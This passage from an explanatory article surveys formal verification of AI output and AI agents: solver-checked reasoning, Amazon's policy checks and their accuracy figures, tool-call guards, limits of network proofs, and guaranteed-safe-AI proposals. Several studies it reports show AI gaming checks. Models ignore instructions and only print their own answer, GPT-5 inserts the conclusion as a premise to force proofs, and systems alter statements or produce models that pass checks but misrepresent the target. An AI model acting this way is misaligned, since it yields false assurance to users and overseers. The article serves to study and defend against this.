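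Newer reasoning models often solve the problem before translating it. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) told three such models to write a program and leave the solving to it. In 85% of 2,000 attempts, the models worked on the solution anyway. Most of the programs searched for the answer again, but 9% took at least part of it from the model's reasoning. In the extreme case, the program only printed the model's answer, so running it added no guarantee that the answer was correct.

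When the model had reached a wrong answer, 32% of the programs that did their own search still found a right one. To keep the model from solving the problem first, the researchers replaced the values in the problem with placeholders, which the program filled in only when it ran. This removed 97% of the premature solving without reducing accuracy.

Training can also make models better at using a solver. In *Sequent-Prover* (2026), a teacher model attempts problems with Z3, and a student model learns from the attempts in which the teacher used the solver properly and reached the correct answer. The teacher therefore needs to succeed only occasionally.

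These studies provide little evidence about the strongest models. Amonkar and colleagues had to exclude Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini because the developers release at most summaries of these models' reasoning. A prover can add little accuracy to a model that already solves such problems reliably, but it still gives users a proof that a separate program can check.

### Checking the steps of an argument

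A correct answer can rest on bad reasoning. VeriCoT, a method by Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, therefore checks every step of a model's chain of thought:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula.
2. Z3 checks whether the formula contradicts or follows from what the argument has established so far.
3. If it does neither, the language model proposes a missing premise, taken from the question, a source document or common sense.
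4. If the premise is consistent with the rest and makes the step follow, VeriCoT accepts the step and lists the premise for the user. Otherwise, it marks the step as ungrounded.

In one example, a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies for a benefit, and Charlie was born in 2005. The step "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" also needs the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The mistaken step "Charlie is at most 15" is consistent with this premise, because a 14-year-old satisfies both limits, although Feng and colleagues write that it would be a contradiction. Z3 would find the step consistent but unproved. To refute it, VeriCoT would also need a lower limit on Charlie's age.

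The researchers tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Problems | Answers that were correct | Arguments that passed | Correct answers among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% |

Passing the check is good evidence of a correct answer on ProofWriter, but it adds little evidence on the biomedical questions. After the model used the errors to revise its reasoning, between 25% and 60% of arguments passed, but the accuracy of the final answers changed by less than two percentage points. The feedback mainly made the arguments easier to verify.

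When the model could not add premises, only 0.6% to 3.3% of arguments passed. But a false premise can make a bad step pass. When a second language model reviewed the common-sense premises for the tax problems, it judged 16% unacceptable. *Know Your Limits* (2026) describes a similar problem with contracts. Language models often rely on an assumption that the contract does not state, and so accept a conclusion that a solver leaves undecided.

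Kim and colleagues examined whether models add premises to complete a proof. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems to translate and prove in Lean. When the models did both at once, they usually reported failure rather than force a proof, even when they were told which answer to prove. The researchers then had each model finalise its formulas before starting the proof. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs, and in 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, the added premise was the conclusion itself.

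Comparing the formulas before and after the proof shows whether a model added premises, but it does not reveal errors in the original translation. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added premises, and its errors were in the translation. In one problem, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and a language model that reviewed the formulas missed the mistake.

### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

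Companies can avoid relying on new premises for each answer by translating their written policy once and having people review the result. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells this as a service called Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how it works. A language model extracts variables and rules from the customer's document. According to AWS's documentation, the customer then receives a report that links each rule to its source and scores how completely and accurately the rules cover the document. The customer can also write tests, much like those for the loan policy.

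When a chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. An SMT solver checks whether the translations agree in meaning. If they do, it compares them with the policy and returns one of four results:

- **Valid:** the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises.
- **Invalid:** the conclusion contradicts them.
- **Satisfiable:** the conclusion may be true or false.
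- **Impossible:** the premises contradict the policy.

The last result matters because any conclusion would follow from contradictory formulas.

In one example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The basic fee is $37.50. A 40% discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax bring it to $35.75, slightly more than the senior has. But visitors can also buy credits for 60 cents each and use them as dollars for up to half the fee. Using credits reduces the discount to 25%, but with 15 credits the total is only $35.34, so the chatbot is wrong. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

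The service returned "satisfiable", with one case in which the visitor gets in and one in which she does not. This result kept the wrong answer from being approved but did not identify it as wrong. The visitor had asked whether there was any way to get in, but the formulas left open whether she would buy credits.

Reviewing the rules makes a large difference. An and colleagues tested the service on Ryanair's refund policy. Under the first version of the rules, passengers who did not take a flight that operated got no refund, but passengers who were denied boarding did. These rules contradicted each other for a question about denied boarding, so the service returned "impossible", which revealed that the first rule needed an exception. Several hours of revision reduced the wrong approvals from 2 out of 13 to 0 out of 20 and raised the share of correct answers that the service approved from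 25% to 45.5%. About two-thirds of the tests had been available during the revision, so results on new questions might be worse.

### What the 99% figure measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The company repeated the 99% figure in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*. A customer could easily take this to mean that the service recognises 99 out of 100 correct answers. The main test by An and colleagues gives a very different picture:

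| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Incorrect answers | 10 | 548 |

The figure above 99% in their paper is for soundness, which they define as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. Ten of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals, so soundness was 99.4%. Accuracy, as usually defined, was 42.4%, because the service approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. Of the answers it approved, 5.6% were wrong.

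This is also much weaker than soundness in logic, which allows no false proofs. A service that never approved anything would score 100%. The score also depends on the mix of answers. If every answer in the test had been incorrect, the same error rate would have given a score of 98.2%.

An and colleagues chose this measure because companies want to know how likely a request is to result in a wrong approval. They consider the many rejections acceptable, since the chatbot can revise its answer or pass the question to a person. But someone who reads an approved answer needs to know what share of approved answers are wrong.

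The solver's advantage was small by that standard. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the same answers without a solver, it approved 622 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, so 7.3% of its approvals were wrong. It also approved nearly four times as many correct answers as Amazon's service. However, people had not reviewed the policy rules used in this test. Amazon's service also returns the rules behind each verdict, which an auditor can inspect.

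*Position* (2026) argues for keeping a solver because a language model acting as a judge can offer only probable soundness. The solver does have this advantage in the step from formulas to verdict, but the ten wrong approvals show that the whole service, including its translations, is also only probably right.

### Checking an agent's actions

Language models increasingly act as agents that call software tools, for example to issue refunds or transfer money. A tool call is easier to check than a written answer because it already has a fixed form, such as `cancel_order(order_id, refund_target)`. Usually, only the rules that govern the call need to be translated into formal logic.

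In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turns each rule of a policy into a small program and lists the tool calls that trigger it. For example, the program for a refund rule runs before the agent can cancel an order, and receives the order, the payment source and the proposed refund destination. The model also writes a formal specification of each rule and a Lean proof that the program meets the specification. If the model misreads a rule, it can write a specification that states the wrong requirement and a correct proof that the program meets it.

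Some rules depend on the agent's earlier actions, such as a rule that it must confirm a customer's identity before any transfer. *LEANGUARD* (2026) therefore checks each call against a reviewed policy, the agent's action history, and a trusted record of the current state. Its guarantee holds only if the policy and the record are correct.

*Soteria* (2026) checks an agent's whole plan before it starts. It uses Dafny to prove that every tool call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every possible run obeys the policy. For instance, if a transfer requires a sufficient balance, a plan to transfer $500 passes only if it first establishes that the account holds at least that much.

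Solvers can also help find mistakes in the translated rules. *MANTRA* (2026) uses Z3 to search for short sequences of tool calls on which two formal descriptions of the same procedure conflict. For example, one description might allow an agent to assign a warehouse worker to an order before checking the stock, while the other forbids it. The search cannot find a mistake that both descriptions share.

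### The errors that remain

A prover reliably catches only one of the four main kinds of error:

| Error | Example | Does the prover catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid inference | Dana has the required guarantor, so she will receive a loan | Yes, if the translation is correct |
| False premise | Dana does not really have a guarantor | Only if it contradicts other formulas |
| Wrong translation | "Only" becomes "all" | Only if the formulas don't run or contradict each other |
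| Missing rule | Transfers above $1,000 need approval, so an agent makes two of $600 | No |

Translation errors are common enough to matter, and they may be most common in incorrect steps, where the check is most needed. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student's small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, produced a formula that Lean rejected. The system then corrected the mistake so that Lean would accept the formula, although its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning.

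Checking only that formulas run misses many errors. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examines 145 translations into Lean that an evaluation had rejected. Reviewers classified 132 of them as real translation errors, including statements that are true whatever the original sentence means.

Even these measurements are uncertain because the reference answers contain mistakes. Olausson and colleagues found errors in 22 of the 204 FOLIO problems they planned to use. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, concludes that such errors and inconsistent test methods make it hard to identify the best approach.

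Comparing several translations, as Amazon does, helps only when the models make different mistakes. *FOL-Proof* (2026) instead uses a hand-built grammar of English to derive the possible readings of a sentence, and accepts a translation only if it is logically equivalent to one of them. This check would catch the reversed "only" in Dana's case if the grammar handles the word correctly. If a sentence is ambiguous, though, the accepted formula may express a reading the writer did not intend.

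## What a proved specification leaves out

A mistranslated rule can make a valid proof misleading, as in the COMPAS audit, and rounding can break a proved property in the deployed program. But even with a faithful encoding and exact arithmetic, a proof can leave out much of what a learned system's users care about.

### Five gaps between a proof and its purpose

Much of what people ask models to recognise or avoid has no formal definition. Dolcetti and colleagues note that properties are harder to identify and formalise for generative models than for classifiers, and mention plagiarism as something developers might want to rule out. Suppose a publisher wants a proof that a model's article is not plagiarised. A program can prove that the article shares no run of ten words with any book in a database. A close paraphrase would pass this test, though many editors would call it plagiarism, and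 a properly credited ten-word quotation would fail. The publisher can refine the definition, but editors will still find cases where it doesn't match their judgement.

Local robustness avoids this difficulty because it needs no definition of a dog or a road sign. In the version that Cordeiro and colleagues give, a network f is robust around an input x̂ if

‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x with ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε,

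where δ and ε are small constants and ‖ ‖ measures distance. The formula does not mention the right answer. If a network reads a 30 km/h sign as 80, a proof of robustness shows that it also reads 80 on every slightly altered copy of the photograph. A network that gives the same answer to every photograph is robust everywhere.

The formula also covers fewer changes than the word "robust" suggests. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel leaves it just as easy to read, but changes some pixels at the edges of the strokes from nearly 0 to nearly 1. A proof that allows each pixel to change by up to 0.1 does not apply to the moved digit.

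Ideally, a specification would cover exactly the inputs that the network will receive in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues explain that in most cases no precise mathematical definition of this set exists. The usual substitute is a small region around each training example, which leaves many of those inputs outside every verified region. If one training example is a photograph of a road sign, a photograph of the same sign taken from slightly closer or in snow probably lies outside all the regions. Covering every possible image would not solve the problem, because most combinations of pixels are noise and have no right answer.

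This gap is easier to manage when a network has few inputs. If a lender has verified its network for incomes up to 200,000, a simple program can check each application against that limit and send those with larger incomes to a person. A similar check on photographs would send nearly all of them to a person.

A proof about a larger system can also rest on a wrong model of the world. The proof about the car in a crosswind assumes that the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. When the car comes out of a tunnel, the change might be 2. The same calculation guarantees only that the next position is within 1.25 + 0.75 + 2 = 4 metres of the middle of the road, but the edge is 3 metres from the middle. The network still has its proved property and the theorem is still true, but the theorem does not apply to this gust.

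Cameras make modelling harder because no simple equation gives the picture a camera will take from a given position. In one approach that Dolcetti and colleagues describe, researchers train a generative network to turn the system's states into plausible pictures and obtain guarantees for those pictures. The guarantees do not cover reflections or a dirty lens if the generated pictures never show them.

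Finally, a proof about a network no longer applies once the network's weights change. For inputs between 0 and 1, the network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) never exceeds 1.2. If retraining multiplies the second term by 1.3, the output at (1, 1) becomes 1.3. Dolcetti and colleagues suggest incremental verification for regularly updated models. Here, retraining leaves the weights inside the two ReLUs unchanged, so a verifier could keep its bounds on the ReLUs' outputs and redo only the last step. Shielding avoids the problem because its proof doesn't depend on the network's weights.

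### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think people can narrow these gaps enough to make even very powerful AI provably safe. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that provable safety is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their argument relies on the fact that a small program can check a proof, however clever or untrustworthy its author is. People could have an untrusted AI system write a program and a proof that the program meets their requirements, then run the program only if the proof passes the check.

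In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark applies this idea to trained networks. His example, which he calls a toy example, is a network that has learned to add numbers. An automated tool analyzes the network and writes the algorithm it finds as Python code. The researchers then put this code into Dafny and prove that it adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training set. As with the Pong-playing decision tree, the proved program would have to replace the network.

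*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a more general framework with three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
- A **safety specification** states which of these effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

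The antibiotic-dosing device discussed earlier under whole systems is a small example. Its world model is a set of equations for the drug's concentration in the body, its specification is the safe limit, and Marabou and Rocq together act as the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees for far more capable systems. A guarantee can also be an upper limit on a probability, such as the chance of serious harm in a year.

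Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up these ideas in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. It aims to build a "gatekeeper" that would use a world model and proofs to check what an AI agent does in a particular area, such as running a power grid.

By late 2026, AI systems could write proofs about large programs within weeks, but proofs about physical systems still mostly concerned small networks. A gatekeeper for a frontier language model would have to check the model's actions from outside.

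### Objections and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything close to complete sets of symbolic rules. A prover therefore lacks the premises needed to derive what an AI system will do in the real world.

One reply is that a guarantee needs limits rather than exact predictions. The proof about the car, for example, assumes only a limit on how fast the wind changes. Where no firm limit is realistic, the world model can use probabilities, but these are reliable only if the model is. Suppose a certificate puts the chance of harm at no more than one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The certificate then guarantees only that the overall chance of harm is at most about 1%. Almost all of that 1% comes from doubt about the model, so a better proof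 would hardly reduce it.

Dickson also argues that even with complete rules, it would be very hard to measure the initial conditions accurately enough. In a system where errors double every second, an error of one millimetre grows to more than a kilometre in 20 seconds. A proof that calculates forward from one measurement soon has to allow for almost any outcome.

A controller that keeps taking measurements can avoid this growth. The proof about the car covers a journey of any length despite sensor errors, because the network uses only the two latest readings. This approach works when sensors are fast and the system can correct its course. It offers little help with an AI system that influences public opinion, whose effects are hard to measure and may be irreversible.

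Biology is especially hard to specify. FAR.AI's *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Researchers don't know what much of human DNA does, for example, and a full specification would also involve quantum chemistry. A defender of formal verification could choose a narrower task, such as proving that a synthesis machine refuses every DNA sequence on a list of known pathogens, rather than proving that a sequence is harmless. This is an ordinary statement about software, but proving it gives no protection against dangerous sequences that are not on the list.

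Dickson notes that engineers have understood these practical limits for decades. Defenders of the programme accept that the rare use of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles, but argue that the past is a poor guide because attackers will become much more powerful over the next decade and AI systems are likely to become more mathematically sophisticated.

There is also an economic objection. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes AI-written, verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Developers who built only verified tools would lose out to competitors who built generally capable AI. Tegmark's answer is to make it illegal to build AGI without quantitative safety bounds, just as companies cannot sell drugs without quantitative evidence of safety. Such a law would remove the competitive disadvantage wherever it applied. However,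 the comparison with drugs supports requiring quantitative evidence better than it supports requiring proofs, since the evidence for drugs comes from trials on samples of patients.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

For ordinary software, proofs have become much easier to produce. Kleppmann (2025) forecast in *Prediction* that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. Language models suit this work because an invalid proof does little harm, since the proof checker rejects it and the model generates another.

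Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration so far. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software by fuzzing.

The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, each of which passes data to a library through a particular entry point and checks for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains how the researchers turned each test's expected result into a statement that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could cover them all.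 Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks.

The proofs have about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 for each instruction. Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

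The guarantee covers 239 entry points, not everything the libraries can do. The model of the computer assumes a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory, a single thread and no dynamic linking (loading other libraries as the program runs). Most phones and servers use other kinds of processor, so they run differently compiled versions of the libraries. OpenNET also lists faulty hardware among the risks the proofs leave out.

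The property is also weak. An image library that returned a black picture for every file would satisfy it if no assertion in the test checked the picture.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved much richer properties of a single library, libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.

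| | Anthropic and Theorem | AlphaProof Code |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | libsignal |
| Property | No crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion | Secrecy and authentication |
| Source of the specification | Existing fuzz tests | An AI agent with human guidance |
| Processor in the model | RISC-V | AArch64, common in phones |
| Checker | Rocq's kernel | Lean's kernel |
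| Lines of proof | About 180 million | About 6.5 million |

The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of the processor's instructions, which readers have to trust or review. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof.

### Why trained networks do not benefit as much

Anthropic's project started with a useful specification, because almost everyone agrees that a library should not crash. Proving that a neural network never crashes is much less useful. A typical network carries out the same multiplications and additions on every input, so it can run without crashing whatever it has learned. Claude could prove that a pedestrian detector's software runs without crashing on every picture, and the detector could still miss a pedestrian.

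Written code also contains reasons that a proof can use. If a programmer checks the length of a file before reading from it, a proof can use that check to show that the program never reads past the end. Training leaves no such explicit steps in a network's weights. Gross and colleagues, working with small transformers, had to discover how the network solved its task before they could write a short proof.

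### The effort moves to specifications

When AI systems write the proofs, people still have to decide what to prove, and a valid proof of the wrong specification is useless. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) of the company Runtime Verification give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. The specification could require that items leave in the order they arrived, that no part blocks another, or only that the queue never corrupts memory. Its author must also decide whether to allow for the computer running out of memory.

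Language models are still unreliable at writing the formal model of a program. Researchers asked Claude to model the way Etcd, a widely used database, implements a protocol called Raft. Tolmach and Klaus recount that Claude essentially reproduced the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading language models, the formal models scored nearly 100% for syntax but around 46% for agreement with the real program.

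The formal theorem can also misstate the intended claim. Tolmach and Klaus describe a language model that translated the false claim "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into Lean. The right value is 9 × 5 = 45. The translation made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Because the condition never holds, the translated claim is provable even though the original is false. They also cite a study in which 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

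Human review does not remove all such errors. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for writing verified programs in Lean. They found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, although its creators had accepted every one.

Testing can expose some of these mistakes before anyone relies on a proof. Anthropic's project also produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. According to OpenNET, the researchers compared it with the standard interpreter on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were known edge cases. Tolmach and Klaus recommend the same kind of comparison for any formal model that can run.

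### How to read a claim of formal proof

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to replace the phrase "formally verified software" with the names of the properties they have proved and the system that has them. Proofs are harder to check than bug reports, which describe a single failure that anyone can reproduce. A proof covers every case, and an error in any of the definitions behind it can undermine the result. People came to trust famous verified systems, such as the compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4, partly through years of peer review and use, and still found bugs in them. AI now produces far more proofs than reviewers can examine this way.

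Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes the Xena blog, suggests questions to ask when someone says that Lean has checked a proof. One is whether the Lean statement matches the claim made in words. For example, one of OpenAI's papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

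Comparing the two statements can take a lot of work. Axiom Math's theorem classifying the finite simple groups imports more than 250,000 lines from a library, including about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. Buzzard considers the fact that the theorem was proved the strongest evidence that its statement is right. This makes sense for a classification, because a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. A proof is much weaker evidence that a software specification is right, because a mistake in the specification can easily make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

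Buzzard also asks whether the code compiles. Checking this is safer in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, because AI-generated code could delete files.

They should then look for axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The Ethereum Foundation did this for a verification of SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The developers' announcement lists standard assumptions, such as that Lean's kernel and their translation of the RISC-V specification are correct. It also lists less common ones, including that the mechanism joining the statements proved about SP1's separate parts is correct. Someone who read only the headline might think the proof covers this mechanism.

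Readers can also run a second proof checker. De Moura says in an interview with Lorica, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), that Lean now has two checkers that are themselves verified and that a third is on the way.

Readers also need to know which supporting software a proof assumes is correct. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a test of a compression program written in Lean. One of the program's main theorems states that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This theorem alone doesn't show that the program makes files smaller, because it would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged. An AI agent ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code, but found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled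 Lean program uses. The theorem does not cover the runtime.
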